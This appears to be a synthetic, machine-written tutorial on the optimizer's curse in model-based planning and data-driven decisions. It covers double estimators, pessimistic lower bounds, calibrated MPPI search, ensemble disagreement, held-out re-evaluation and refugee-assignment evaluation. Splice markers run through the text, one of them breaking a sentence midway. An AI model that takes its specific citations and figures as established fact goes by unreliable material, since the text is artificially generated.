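Double DQN was a compromise, and researchers have since tested how much further separation helps. Like the original Double Q-learning, Deep Double Q-learning (Nagarajan et al., 2025) trains two sets of action values, and each set is used to value the actions chosen by the other. In the main version, the two sets share one neural network except for its final layer. They learn from different random samples of the same stored experience.

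Nagarajan and colleagues ran Deep Double Q-learning on 57 Atari games, five times per game. Double DQN overestimated in every game except Montezuma's Revenge, in which it never scored. Deep Double Q-learning overestimated less than Double DQN in 42 of the 57 games and performed better in 47. Its interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results after scaling by human scores, was 31% higher than Double DQN's.

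They also varied how much the two sets of values had in common.

| What the two sets of values share | Interquartile mean compared with Double DQN | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|
| All layers except the last | 31% higher | Usually the most of the three |
| Only the layers that process the image | 32% higher | Less, often an underestimate |
| No layers | 23% higher | Least, often an underestimate |

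In further tests on 11 games, Nagarajan and colleagues stored the experience for each set separately, so that no experience trained both. This reduced overestimation again, but it lowered the scores slightly when the two sets shared most of a network, and severely when they had separate networks.

Deep Double Q-learning also makes half as many updates as Double DQN, which might by itself slow the build-up of overestimates. But when Nagarajan and colleagues doubled the number of updates, it still overestimated less than Double DQN, so the second set of values does help reduce overestimation. The study does not show that lower overestimation caused the higher scores, because the versions that overestimated least did not score highest, and separating the two sets also changes what each can learn.

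### Choosing with one world model and valuing with another

The robot's engineers can apply the double estimator by fitting two world models. They would divide their recordings into two halves, keeping each run whole so that neighbouring moments of the same motion do not end up in both halves. They would fit model A to one half and model B to the other. The planner would choose a plan using model A, with no limit on the search, and the engineers would take the forecast for that plan from model B.

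Valuing the chosen plan with a second model works for any search method if the two models' errors are independent. CEM and gradient planners can exploit model A over many rounds, but model B is not used in the search, so its errors cannot influence the choice. The planner also doesn't need a second model at every step of a dynamic programming calculation. In the earlier task with 100 steps and ten equally good actions at each, working backwards overestimated the return by 154. Valuing the finished policy once, with independent and unbiased reward estimates, would reduce that error to zero on average.

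Setting aside half the recordings for a second estimate makes the model used in the search less accurate. Suppose again that the robot has 1,000 plans whose true returns have a standard deviation of 5, and that a model fitted to all the recordings has errors with the same standard deviation. If those errors come only from limited data, halving the recordings raises their standard deviation to about 7.1. The chosen plan's true return then averages 9.4 points above the list's mean instead of 11.5. The robot gives up about 2 points of real return to remove an average overestimate of 11.5 points from its forecast. Shrinkage would remove the same overestimate without this loss, but only if the engineers know the prior and the size of the errors.

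Mannor and colleagues used this approach when they valued their optimized mailing policy with a model fitted to the other 99% of the records. The valuation was very precise because this second share was so large. But both models described customers with the same set of states, so the comparison could not reveal an error in that description.

### Errors that both models share

The errors of two models fitted to different recordings are independent only where they come from chance differences between the recordings. Many errors have other causes. If a camera is slightly misaligned, or the engineers made all the recordings on a freshly cleaned table, both halves of the data contain the same distortion. If both models use the same network design, they may also smooth over the same abrupt contact between arm and block.

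The effect of shared errors is easy to calculate if both models' errors are normal and equally large. Let ρ be the correlation between the two models' errors on the same plan, and suppose errors on different plans are independent. If model A overestimates the return of the plan it selects by x, model B overestimates it by ρx on average. Double estimation therefore removes a share 1 − ρ of the disappointment. If the forecast would be 11.5 points too high using either model alone, and ρ is 0.6, the forecast from model B is still about 7 points too high.

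Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't solve this problem. It reduces the errors that differ between the halves but not the ones they share, so ρ rises. The total disappointment falls, but the second model removes a smaller share of what remains.

The correlation is also likely to be highest for the plans that a strong search finds. If neither half of the data contains a push hard enough to tip the block over, both models may predict too high a return for such a push, and model B's estimate would then not correct model A's. An engineer who measured ρ on ordinary pushes would therefore overestimate how much of the error model B removes.

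Bias that exists before selection also survives a second estimate. In the earlier choice between a ten-step plan and a plan that returns exactly 1, both were worth 1, and the forecast for the winner was 0.76 too high. Suppose model A makes the choice and an equally accurate, independent model B supplies the forecast. Model A picks the ten-step plan half the time, and model B predicts an average return of 1.52 for it, so the forecast for the chosen plan averages 1.26. The second model removes the 0.50 of bias that came from selection and leaves the 0.26 that existed before it.

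The Atari results of Nagarajan and colleagues fit this account, though they concern action values and not world models. Each step that made the two sets of values less alike, whether by separating their layers or their data, reduced overestimation. The results also suggest that separation can go too far, since the pair of estimators with separate networks and separate experience performed worst. For a robot, it may be more promising to change the source of the second model, for example by recording its data on another day with harder pushes, or by valuing the plan in a physics simulator instead of a second neural network.

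## When does a pessimistic lower bound help?

A pessimistic lower bound helps when some predictions are much less reliable than others, the planner can identify them, and at least one reliable plan is close to the best. It guards against plans that score well only because the model has little data on them. But it also makes the planner sometimes reject an unfamiliar plan that is better. If all predictions are equally reliable, the bound lowers the forecasts without changing the choice.

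### The rule and its guarantee

Engineers give each plan an allowance b for the error in its predicted return V, and the planner picks the plan with the highest V − b. Suppose each plan's predicted return is within b of its true return μ.

1. μ(chosen) is at least V(chosen) − b(chosen), because the chosen plan's score is too high by at most its allowance.
2. V(chosen) − b(chosen) is at least V(best) − b(best), because the planner picked the highest lower bound.
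3. V(best) is at least μ(best) − b(best), because the best plan's score is too low by at most its allowance.

These steps show that μ(chosen) is at least μ(best) − 2b(best), so the regret is at most twice the best plan's allowance, even though nobody knows which plan is best. Step 1 also means that the true return can't fall below the lower bound, so a planner that uses the bound as its forecast never overestimates the return.

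Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) give this proof in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms* and call the result folklore. They also cite a stronger version by Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare. It states that, for any plan, the regret is at most that plan's shortfall from the best plan plus twice its allowance. The regret is therefore small if at least one nearly optimal plan is predicted accurately enough to need only a small allowance.

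A planner that takes the highest score has a weaker guarantee. Its regret can reach b(best) + b(chosen), and the chosen plan may have the largest allowance on the list. Suppose the robot arm's best plan is a familiar push with a true return of 84 and an allowance of 2, and another plan is an untried hard push with a true return of 60 and an allowance of 30. The hard push may score 90 and be chosen, for a regret of 24. A planner that takes the highest lower bound would choose the familiar push, because its lower bound is at least 80 and the hard push's can't exceed 60.

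### The price of covering every candidate

The guarantee holds only if every error stays within its allowance. An allowance of 1.96 standard deviations covers a single normal error with 95% probability, but among 1,000 plans about 50 errors would exceed it.

The union bound gives a safe allowance because the probability that at least one error exceeds its allowance is at most the sum of the individual probabilities. A normal error with a standard deviation of 1 exceeds an allowance b, in either direction, with a probability of at most 2exp(−b²/2). For 1,000 plans and 95% joint coverage, we set 1,000 × 2exp(−b²/2) = 0.05, which gives b = √(2 ln 40,000), or about 4.6. Using exact normal probabilities instead of this bound reduces the allowance to 4.06.

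| Number of plans | Allowance from the formula | Allowance from exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.96 |
| 10 | 3.46 | 2.81 |
| 1,000 | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.92 | 5.45 |

The union bound doesn't require independent errors, and the allowance grows slowly with the number of plans, but it is already large for a short list. If the true returns and the errors of the robot's 1,000 plans each have a standard deviation of 5 points, the winning score is 11.5 points too high on average. Subtracting an allowance of 23 points makes the forecast 11.5 points too low on average, which is just as inaccurate.

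Many systems subtract only one standard deviation, so the optimizer's curse affects the lower bounds too. Among 1,000 equally good plans with independent normal errors, the winner's lower bound would still exceed the plan's true return by 2.24 standard deviations on average.

### Equal and unequal allowances

Subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking. So when every option has the same number of observations, pessimistic and optimistic adjustments both lead to the same choice as the raw averages.

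Unequal allowances do change the choice. In the earlier example of ten equally good plans, where one plan's error standard deviation is 3 and the others' is 1, the noisy plan had the highest score about 31% of the time. If the planner subtracts each plan's error standard deviation from its score, this falls to about 13%, close to the 10% that an equal chance would give. Subtracting two standard deviations reduces it to about 4%, so the planner chooses the noisy plan too rarely, even though it is as good as the others.

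A pessimistic lower bound subtracts a chosen number of error standard deviations from each plan's score. The engineers choose that number according to how cautious they want to be, and the rule ignores anything they already know about the plans. Plan A scored 10 with an error standard deviation of 1, and plan B scored 12 with one of 5. Subtracting more than half a standard deviation from each score favours A, even if plans like B are usually so much better that shrinkage would favour B.

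Subtracting the same allowance from every plan's predicted return can still change the robot's choice if it has a fallback whose return is known. A plan that scores 92 with an allowance of 23 has a lower bound of 69, so a cautious robot would choose a fallback that reliably earns 75.

### Pessimism in learned world models

Lower bounds became common in offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns a policy from fixed recordings and can't test actions whose outcomes it is unsure of. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, applied these bounds to learned world models.

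MOPO, by Yu and colleagues, subtracts a penalty from each predicted reward in proportion to the model's estimated uncertainty about that step. A policy can still pass through an uncertain region if the predicted reward there is high enough. MOReL, by Kidambi and colleagues, instead adds absorbing states, which the agent can't leave, at highly uncertain transitions, according to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*. Entering one earns a low reward, so the optimizer learns to avoid the actions that lead there.

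Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, analysed such penalties theoretically. They divide the regret of a learned policy into parts, one of which they call spurious correlation. It arises because the errors and the chosen policy both depend on the same data, which is also the cause of the optimizer's curse. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, works backwards from the last step:

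1. Estimate the value of each action from the data and from the values already calculated for the next step.
2. Subtract an allowance for the error in that estimate.
3. Limit the result to the range of possible returns.
4. Choose the action with the highest result in each state, and use that result as the state's value.

If every allowance is large enough, the regret is at most twice the sum of the allowances along the best policy's path, averaged over the paths it might take. Jin and colleagues therefore don't need data on bad actions, but their guarantee is weak when data on the best policy is missing. They also proved that, for tasks whose rewards and transition probabilities are linear in known features, no method can do better in the worst case, except by factors that depend on the number of features and the length of the task.

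*False Correlation Reduction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the bound for discounted rewards. If every step needs an allowance of u and the discount factor is 0.99, the bound is 200u. The remaining problem, according to the paper, is to find an allowance that is both valid and small.

Allowances set separately for each step can add up to far more than a whole plan needs. In the earlier task with 100 steps and ten equally good actions at each, working backwards gave a forecast that was 154 too high. Covering all 1,000 estimated rewards requires an allowance of 4.6 per step, or 460 per plan, which makes the forecast 306 too low. A union bound over all 10^100 complete plans requires an allowance of only about 216 per plan, because the independent errors in a sum of 100 rewards partly cancel. Subtracting this smaller allowance would make the forecast 62 too low.

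### Is pessimism better than taking the highest score?

Xiao and colleagues found that pessimism is not always better. They compared three rules for choosing between options with independent data on each, where the error in an average shrinks as 1/√n after n observations. The rules add an allowance for error to each average, subtract it, or use the average as it is. All three have nearly the best possible worst-case regret.

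Subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each plan's predicted return can work much better or much worse than adding it. Suppose the data cover some plans well and others hardly at all. If the well-tested plans include a good one and no bad ones, subtracting the allowance selects a good plan, while adding it may select a bad, untested one. If instead the data cover all the bad plans well and the good ones hardly at all, subtracting the allowance selects a bad plan, while adding it selects a good one. Xiao and colleagues proved that no rule is close to the best in every case, because for any rule there are cases where its regret is arbitrarily many times that of another reasonable rule.

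One paper gives a reason to prefer pessimism. Its regret bound for the pessimistic rule is small if at least one good plan is well tested. Its bound for the optimistic rule is small only if all the plans worse than some good plan are well tested, and its bound for choosing by raw averages requires both conditions. If a random five of ten plans are well tested, the pessimistic rule has a better bound than the optimistic one with a probability of at least 99.6%. In simulations of actual regret, the pessimistic and optimistic rules each did best half the time when there were only two plans. As the number of plans grew, the share of cases in which the pessimistic rule did best of the three approached 100%.

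These results support pessimism for a robot whose recordings come from skilled operators, because the data then cover good plans. They support it less if the recordings come from a cautious controller that never tried the best motions.

### How far can a planner safely search?

MPPI weights many plans instead of choosing one, so it can be cautious by keeping the weights more equal. Bakshi and Bose derived the best way to do this when all that is known about the errors is how widely they vary across the plans MPPI samples before using any scores.

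Equal weights amount to no search. Let w be a plan's weight divided by its equal share, so a plan with w = 3 has three times its share. The distance moved from the proposals, s, is the standard deviation of w across them, and σ is the error spread across them. The predicted gain is the increase in the average predicted return when the planner changes from equal weights to the new ones. It exceeds the true gain by the average of

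(w − 1) × (error − average error)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most σ × s. Therefore,

guaranteed gain = predicted gain − σ × s

No better guarantee is possible without further information, because the errors might overrate each plan in exact proportion to its extra weight.

For example, suppose 256 plans have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, and the error spread is 0.5. The planner divides its weight equally among the highest-scoring plans.

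| Plans that share the weight | Predicted gain | Distance moved | Guaranteed gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best 128 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Best 64 | 1.27 | 1.7 | 0.40 |
| Best 16 | 1.95 | 3.9 | 0.01 |
| Best 1 | 2.83 | 16.0 | −5.2 |

The optimal weights are zero below a cutoff c and rise linearly above it: w = max(0, (V − c)/λ). The planner adjusts λ, which acts as a temperature, until λ × s = σ. In the example, about 40% of the plans receive some weight, and the guaranteed gain is 0.53. If σ is at least as large as the standard deviation of the scores, no weights can guarantee a gain, and the planner should not search.

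The rule builds on 2025 work on language models by Huang and colleagues, who showed that penalties based on s² give guarantees that the more common KL-divergence penalties cannot. MPPI's exponential weights correspond to a KL penalty.

The guarantee covers even the worst errors of a given spread, but ordinary errors do much less harm. If the errors in the example were independent and normal, the single best plan's true gain would average about 2.1. In Bakshi and Bose's robot tasks, the rule did not lose at any of 2,042 states when given the true error spread. Hard search with ordinary MPPI gained more on average in ten of 13 settings, but it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations at its worst state.

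### A comparison of fixes

The true error spread is unknown on a deployed robot, so Bakshi and Bose estimated it from 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals. If the scorer puts a share c of the pairs in the right order, the estimated correlation between predicted and true returns is ρ = sin(π(c − ½)), and the estimated error spread σ is the standard deviation of the scores times √(1 − ρ²). With 75 pairs in the right order, ρ is about 0.71 and σ is about 0.71 times the scores' standard deviation. With 50 or fewer in the right order, the planner doesn't search.

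They compared this calibrated rule with a cautious ensemble, which scores each plan by the mean of five scorers' predictions minus one standard deviation, and then searches extensively. The table gives the average true returns.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
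| Equal weights, no search | 233 | 418 | 852 | 852 | 1,051 |
| Hard search, one scorer | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search, cautious ensemble | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Calibrated search | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

On the drawer task with synthetic labels, the cautious ensemble raised the return from 504 to 801 and opened the drawer in all ten runs. This undid most of the harm from searching hard, but the return was higher still, at 852, without any search. With human labels, the ensemble opened the drawer in only one of ten runs. On the plate task, its return was slightly lower than a single scorer's.

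Calibrated search was the safest method on the arm tasks. With human labels, it did not search, which was the right choice there. But it earned less than the cloned policy on the drawer and plate tasks, and it lost some of the benefit of search on the window task, where harder search had helped.

A program ranked the calibration pairs in the table by true return. When a person ranked them instead, the result depended on the labeller. Rankings from the labeller who had trained the scorer made it seem more accurate than it was, and the robot opened the drawer in only five of ten runs. With the other labeller's rankings, it opened the drawer in all ten. It also succeeded in all ten with the first labeller's rankings after a correction for the many pairs that labeller couldn't tell apart.

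### Why ensembles miss their own mistakes

An ensemble's disagreement can reveal only errors that differ between its members. In Bakshi and Bose's experiments, disagreement understated the true error spread by a factor of up to 2.8, because all five scorers had learned from the same labels. If the members' errors are equally large and have correlation r, their disagreement reflects only the part of the error they don't share, which is √(1 − r) times the total. A factor of 2.8 corresponds to a correlation of nearly 0.9.

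Multiplying the disagreement by 2.8 wouldn't solve the problem, because the factor varies between plans. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the synthetic-label scorers disagreed about the unfamiliar states that hard search reached, so the penalty steered the robot away from those states. With human labels, the planner seemed to exploit errors that the scorers shared, and the penalty had little effect. A lower bound based on such an ensemble may be above the true return, so the guarantee of limited regret no longer applies.

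### A certificate based on the data

Instead of asking a model how uncertain it is, engineers can check how well its training data cover the planner's actions. Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, do this for world models that generate a video of what each action would lead to. Their method, CURE, compares the planner with each fixed action:

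certificate = predicted advantage − model error × difference in support

CURE measures the model error on recordings set aside for validation. To calculate the difference in support, it divides the probability that the planner takes an action by the probability of that action in the data. It does the same for the fixed action and measures the distance between the two sets of ratios. The certificate thus has the same form as the guaranteed gain for MPPI.

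Suppose 99% of the recordings show a gentle push and 1% a hard one, and the planner always chooses the hard push. The difference in support between this plan and always pushing gently is about 10, so a model error of 0.05 requires an allowance of 0.5. If half the recordings showed each push, the difference would be 2 and the allowance 0.1. A predicted advantage of 0.3 would exceed the allowance in the second case but not in the first.

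Under CURE, a decision passes if its certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every action that the data cover well enough. In a simulated task of pushing blocks on a table, 22% of decisions passed. Those decisions had a regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest, on a scale where the best available action has a regret of 0 and a random action averages 1. When the data rarely departed from a default action, only 4% of decisions passed, compared with 37% when they often did. The check leaves out poorly covered actions, so a decision that passes may still miss a better action among them.

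Kim and colleagues also tested ordinary lower bounds. With moderately good coverage, subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation across a single model's generated videos gave an average regret of 0.276 over four tasks. The standard planner gave 0.257, a lower bound from ten models gave 0.236, and the full CURE method gave 0.178. The standard planner already favoured actions that were common in the data, so these results don't compare pessimism with a purely greedy choice. CURE's lead can't be attributed to the certificate alone, because the method also retrains the model and generates more videos per action.

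### When should a plan replace the policy's action?

Many agents have a trained policy that they can follow if a plan looks doubtful. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Second Thoughts*, use a planner while training such an agent and follow its plan only if the predicted advantage is large enough. After MPPI has found a plan, the world model simulates it four more times. It also simulates the action sequence that the policy, called the actor, would follow. The agent takes the plan's first action only if

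average return of plan − average return of actor's sequence > 2 × standard deviation of actor's returns

Otherwise, it acts on its policy. The standard deviation is taken over repeated simulations of the same actions, so it measures how random the outcome is in the model, not how wrong the model may be. If the simulations consistently show a hard push sliding the block, the lack of any recording of such a push doesn't raise the threshold.

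The rule accepted 47% of proposed plans, compared with 91% for a rule that required only a positive advantage. To check the rule's decisions, Tran and Yu executed the plan and the actor's action from identical simulator states. The plan did better in about 24% of cases in the tenth with the smallest relative advantage and 42% in the tenth with the largest. Plans with larger predicted advantages were therefore more likely to improve on the actor, but most still did not.

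The rule did reduce the damage over longer stretches. From 746 states where the actor would have succeeded, planning caused 13 failures with the rule and 31 without it. From 1,054 states where the actor would have failed, planning led to success in 44 with the rule and 25 without it. On three difficult manipulation tasks, agents trained with the rule succeeded 53% of the time on average, compared with 32% for agents that always followed the plan. The agents used only their trained policies in these final tests, so the gain came from better experience during training. Tran and Yu found that making the planner available about half as often reduced the success rate to 16%, so the agents needed the planner's suggestions.

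### Missed opportunities and missing data

A pessimistic planner can keep choosing the worse plan indefinitely if it also collects its own data. Suppose a familiar push is worth 84 and has an allowance of 2, while an untried hard push is worth 95 and has an allowance of 30. Even if the planner predicts both returns exactly, the lower bounds are 82 and 65. The robot therefore keeps choosing the familiar push, losing 11 points on every run, and never gathers the data that would reduce the hard push's allowance.

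Whether a trial is worthwhile depends on how often the robot will use the result. Suppose a single trial would reveal the hard push's value, which is either 95 or 65. A failure loses 19 points once, while a success gains 11 points on every later run. Over 1,000 runs, the trial is worthwhile even if the chance of success is 1 in 500. This calculation no longer applies if a failure could break the gripper or injure someone.

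In the experiments, collecting data in the right places often helped more than adding caution. When Kim and colleagues added 300 clips of poorly covered actions in the block-pushing task, regret fell from 0.73 to about 0.3. The same number of clips from a planner that stayed close to the existing data reduced it only to 0.41. Bakshi and Bose replaced half the 500 drawer labels with labels on the planner's own motions, and the cautious ensemble's return rose from 801 to 975, above the cloned policy's 898. Engineers can therefore let the robot try uncertain plans in a simulator or under supervision, and require a lower bound once a mistake would have serious consequences.

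## What does held-out re-evaluation correct?

Held-out re-evaluation scores the chosen plan again on evidence that played no part in choosing it. It corrects only the errors that the new evidence does not share with the old. For example, extra simulated runs correct for luck in the earlier runs but repeat every mistake in the simulator. Real trials can correct for both, but they cost more. Held-out evidence loses its independence once engineers use it to choose between plans.

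### Rollout noise and model error

Many learned models are stochastic, so a plan's predicted return varies between simulated runs, or rollouts. Suppose a planner scores 1,000 equally good plans with one rollout each. Each score then contains two errors. The model error is the plan's average return in the model minus its true return. The rollout noise is the return from the single rollout minus the model's average. Assume both errors are normally distributed and independent across plans, with a standard deviation of 3 for the model error and 4 for the rollout noise.

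The variances sum to 9 + 16 = 25, so the scores have a standard deviation of 5. By the table of expected maxima, the winner's score is too high by about 3.24 × 5 = 16.2 points. Each source contributes in proportion to its variance, so rollout noise accounts for 16/25 of the excess, or 10.4 points, and model error for the other 5.8.

If the engineers run the winning plan again in the same model, the new rollouts have new noise, which averages zero, but the model error is the same. The forecast falls by 10.4 points on average and is still 5.8 points too high. Averaging 16 new rollouts reduces the noise in the forecast to a standard deviation of 1, and averaging 1,600 reduces it to 0.1, but neither reduces the 5.8-point overestimate.

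Running more rollouts before choosing reduces the noise in the scores, so the model's errors have more influence on which plan wins. With 16 rollouts per plan, the winner's return is overestimated by only 10.2 points, but 9.2 of those points are now model error. Fresh rollouts would then lower the forecast by only about 1 point, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the model was accurate.

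### Four kinds of fresh evidence

The table ranks fresh evidence by what it removes in the original example, with one rollout per plan.

| Fresh evidence for the winner | What it removes | Average excess left |
|---|---|---|
| New rollouts in the same model | Rollout noise | 5.8 |
| Rollouts in a model trained on other data | Rollout noise and the model errors that differ between the data sets | 3.5, if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.6 |
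| Logged real data kept aside | Both, if the log covers the plan's actions and conditions haven't changed | 0 |
| New real trials | Both, under current conditions | 0 |

The second model works like the double estimator, and it misses whatever errors the two models share.

Logged data can replace a model only if the log shows what happens when someone follows the plan. The standard method, inverse probability weighting, uses only the cases where the logged action matches the plan's action. It divides each outcome by the probability that the logging policy would take that action, so the outcome of an action with a one-in-ten probability counts ten times. The resulting estimate is unbiased if the probabilities are correct and the plan was chosen without using the data.

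Recorded runs that match a plan become rarer as the plan gets longer. If a robot picked at random among ten actions at each step, a given five-step plan would appear in about one recorded run in 100,000. If the robot always followed a fixed controller, the log would contain no runs of any other plan, even a short one. New trials avoid this problem because the engineers can execute exactly the plan they want to evaluate. With real-world noise of 4 points per run, they could estimate the plan's return to within about 1 point from 16 trials.

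### Agreement within an ensemble

Some methods check a policy without fresh evidence. ME-TRPO (Kurutach et al., 2018) trains a policy on simulated runs from an ensemble of learned models. It periodically compares the new policy's predicted return with the old one's in each model, and continues training only while a large enough share of the models predict an improvement. This can stop training when the policy has started to exploit the errors of only a few models.

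The comparison is not independent evidence, because the same models produced the experience that the policy learned from, and all of them were trained on the same real data. Suppose a planner ranks the 1,000 equally good plans by the average prediction of five models, without rollout noise. Each model's errors have a standard deviation of 3, and the errors of any two models on the same plan have a correlation of 0.9. Each model then overestimates the winner's return by 9.3 points on average, and the models' individual errors differ from their shared error by only about 1 point. All five models would normally predict that the winner is much better than an average plan, although it is no better.

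### A gain of 60% where none was possible

Resettlement agencies assign refugees to cities, each of which can take a limited number. Bansak and colleagues in 2018 and Ahani and colleagues in 2021 fitted models to past placements to predict whether a given refugee would find work in a given city. They then computed the assignment with the highest total predicted employment. They used the same models to estimate that such assignments would raise employment by 22% to 75%.

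Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, tested this method on simulated refugees for whom all assignments to cities were equally good. Each refugee's chance of finding work was the average of a personal score and a city score. If two refugees have scores of 0.6 and 0.2 and two cities have scores of 0.5 and 0.1, sending the first refugee to the first city and the second refugee to the second city gives them chances of 0.55 and 0.15. If they swap cities, each has a chance of 0.35. The total is 0.70 either way, so as long as every city fills its places, the assignment can change who finds work but not the expected number who do.

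The simulation matched published figures on refugees' ages, education, countries of origin and placements across 43 locations. In each run, a model learned from 33,000 past refugees and assigned 1,000 new ones. With the method of Bansak and colleagues, the model predicted an employment gain of around 60%. Two other kinds of model predicted smaller gains.

Bastani and colleagues also tried a check that Ahani and colleagues had used. They drew 250 resampled versions of the training data, fitted a model to each, and used all the models to value the same assignment. The check did not reduce the false gain for regularized logistic regression. It reduced the gain for boosted decision trees but left it large. For a type of random forest, most of the gain disappeared, though not in some other versions of the simulation. Resampled data contain many of the same refugees as the original data, so the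 models are fitted to many of the same lucky outcomes.

The simulation shows that this evaluation method would estimate a large gain even if the real matching programmes failed, but it does not show that they do fail. In 2026, after Bastani and colleagues had privately shared their criticism, Bansak and colleagues produced new estimates of the real gains without relying on a model to fill in missing outcomes.

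### Why calibration and cross-validation missed it

Cross-validation tests predictions on refugees the model hasn't seen, but only for the city where each one actually went. A calibration test checks whether about 40% of the refugees given a 40% chance of finding work found it. Both tests average over the historical placements, whereas the optimizer looks for the combinations of refugee and city with the highest predictions.

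A rough calculation shows how small the errors can be. Suppose refugees' real chances of finding work have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and the model adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points for each refugee and city. Refugees predicted to be 10 points above average will average 9.6 points above it, so the calibration looks nearly perfect. The errors also increase the mean squared prediction error by less than half a percent, which cross-validation could easily miss.

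Suppose a model's predictions of a refugee's chance of employment differ across 43 cities only because of error, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The largest of 43 errors averages 2.19 standard deviations, or 6.6 points. If the cities are equally large, the assignment can send nearly every refugee to the city where the model most overestimates their chance of employment. With an average employment rate of one third, the model would predict a gain of about 20%, all of it false. Calibration still looks good because the model predicts which refugees are more employable, but the assignment depends on the predicted differences between cities for the same refugee.

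Valuing the assignment with a second model, trained on separate data, would remove the part of the bias due to chance, but Bastani and colleagues prove that a large bias can remain. To adapt one of their examples to the robot, suppose a push has a force between 0 and 1, and its return rises steadily to 100 at a force of 0.99, then drops to zero at a force of 1. The engineers test forces evenly across the whole range and fit a straight line through the origin. The line's typical error is only about 6 points, but it predicts the highest return, 99.5, at a force of 1, where the true return is zero. With enough data, any second sample gives the same line and the same forecast.

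In that example, a straight line can't fit the true curve. In another, the model can represent the truth, but the error comes from regularization, which keeps a model's coefficients small to prevent overfitting. Refugees' outcomes depend on one personal trait, not on the city, and nearly all of them went to city B. With so few refugees in city A, it is hard to tell from the data whether the trait matters everywhere or only in B. Regularization attributes half of the effect to each possibility. The model then overrates city A for people with low values of the trait, and the optimizer sends them there. A second model trained on other data makes the same split.

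Researchers often evaluate decisions with the same model that chose them. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in *Management Science* from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, used it to optimize a decision and reported the improvement. Of these, 53 used a model to estimate the outcomes of the new decisions, and 35 of those used the same model that had chosen the decisions. Only four papers trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. The search was not exhaustive, since a language model screened the abstracts before the researchers read the papers.

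### Weighting real outcomes

In the refugee simulation, inverse probability weighting was unbiased but too noisy to be useful. Few of the 1,000 new refugees happened to go to the city that the optimizer would have chosen, so each of those few received a large weight. With 43 cities and an employment rate of about one third, the standard error is roughly 12 percentage points. Reducing it to 1 point would take more than 140,000 new refugees. The model's false gain looks much more precise, so it can seem more convincing than the unbiased estimate.

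A doubly robust estimate reduces the noise by combining the two methods. It starts with a model's prediction for the chosen action. Where the logged action matches the chosen one, it adds the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, weighted as before. If the probabilities are known and the data are fresh, the estimate is unbiased even when the model is poor, and a good model only makes it more precise.

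The evaluation data must not have been used to learn the policy or to fit the outcome model. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested this on rules that decide whom to treat when only part of a population can be treated. When the same data were used to learn a rule and estimate its value, doubly robust estimates were too high in all eight settings with known effects. Fitting the outcome model on other data while keeping the rule fixed, a common precaution, made the overestimate 16% to 36% larger.

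For example, suppose the people a rule selects for treatment would have an average outcome of 55 if treated. Half of them received the treatment in the log, and their recorded outcomes average 60 because the rule favoured people with lucky outcomes. An outcome model fitted to the same data partly fits this luck, so it predicts 58 for the treated half and 55 for the others, or 56.5 on average. The correction adds the remaining 2 points, since each treated person counts twice, and the estimate is 58.5. A model fitted to other data predicts 55 for everyone, so the correction adds the full 5 points of luck and the estimate is 60.

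It worked better to learn the rule itself on part of the data, estimate its value on the rest, and rotate the parts. This reduced the bias by 58% to 92%, but it estimates the value of rules learned from less data than the one the organization will use. Seven of Li's eight settings use the same people's records, so the range may not hold for other populations.

These comparisons assumed known logging probabilities. In related tests where Li estimated the probabilities from the log, simple weighting was off by more than 10% in between 37% and 63% of cases, up from 6.3%. Doubly robust estimates hardly changed. A robot's engineers can avoid the problem by recording the probability of each action when the robot takes it.

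### Choosing a policy that a test can confirm

Even an unbiased test may be too noisy to show that a new policy is better than the old one. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2025), in *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization*, account for the coming test by choosing a policy based on both its expected gain and its expected z-score, which is the gain divided by the standard error of the test's estimate. They make this choice using a model fitted to training data, and may also use information about who is in the test set, but not their treatments or outcomes.

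Suppose a past experiment gave a treatment to a random half of 1,000 people, who fall into two groups of 500. In the first group, the treatment raises outcomes by 10 points, and individual outcomes have a standard deviation of 20. In the second group, the treatment raises outcomes by 2 points, and the standard deviation is 100. Outcomes are measured relative to each group's average.

| New policy | Expected gain over the experiment | Standard error | Expected z-score |
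|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 3.0 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Treat all of the first group, leave the second at one half | 2.5 | 0.4 | 5.6 |

Treating everyone has the higher expected gain but would usually fail a significance test. Leaving the second group's treatment probability unchanged removes that group's noise from the comparison but lowers the expected gain by half a point. In general, the policy with the highest expected z-score stays fairly close to the old policy and makes larger changes where the expected benefit is large and the outcomes vary little.

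The choice doesn't bias the test, because it is made without using the test outcomes. But the method relies on a model to predict both the gains and the noise, so a bad model can still lead to a policy that fails the test. The method also needs a logging policy that sometimes took the actions the new policy would take.

### How repeated use wears out a held-out set

Suppose a team tests 100 equally good versions of its planner on the same held-out recordings, and the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the team keeps the version with the highest score, that score will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Although the team didn't use the recordings to build any version, it used them to choose one, so it needs other evidence to forecast how well that version will perform.

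Hu and Tang measured how test questions become less reliable with reuse, using language models that rewrite their own instructions. Each round of the loop produces four rewrites and scores them on the same questions every time. Another 600 questions, which the loop never uses, give a close estimate of each version's true accuracy.

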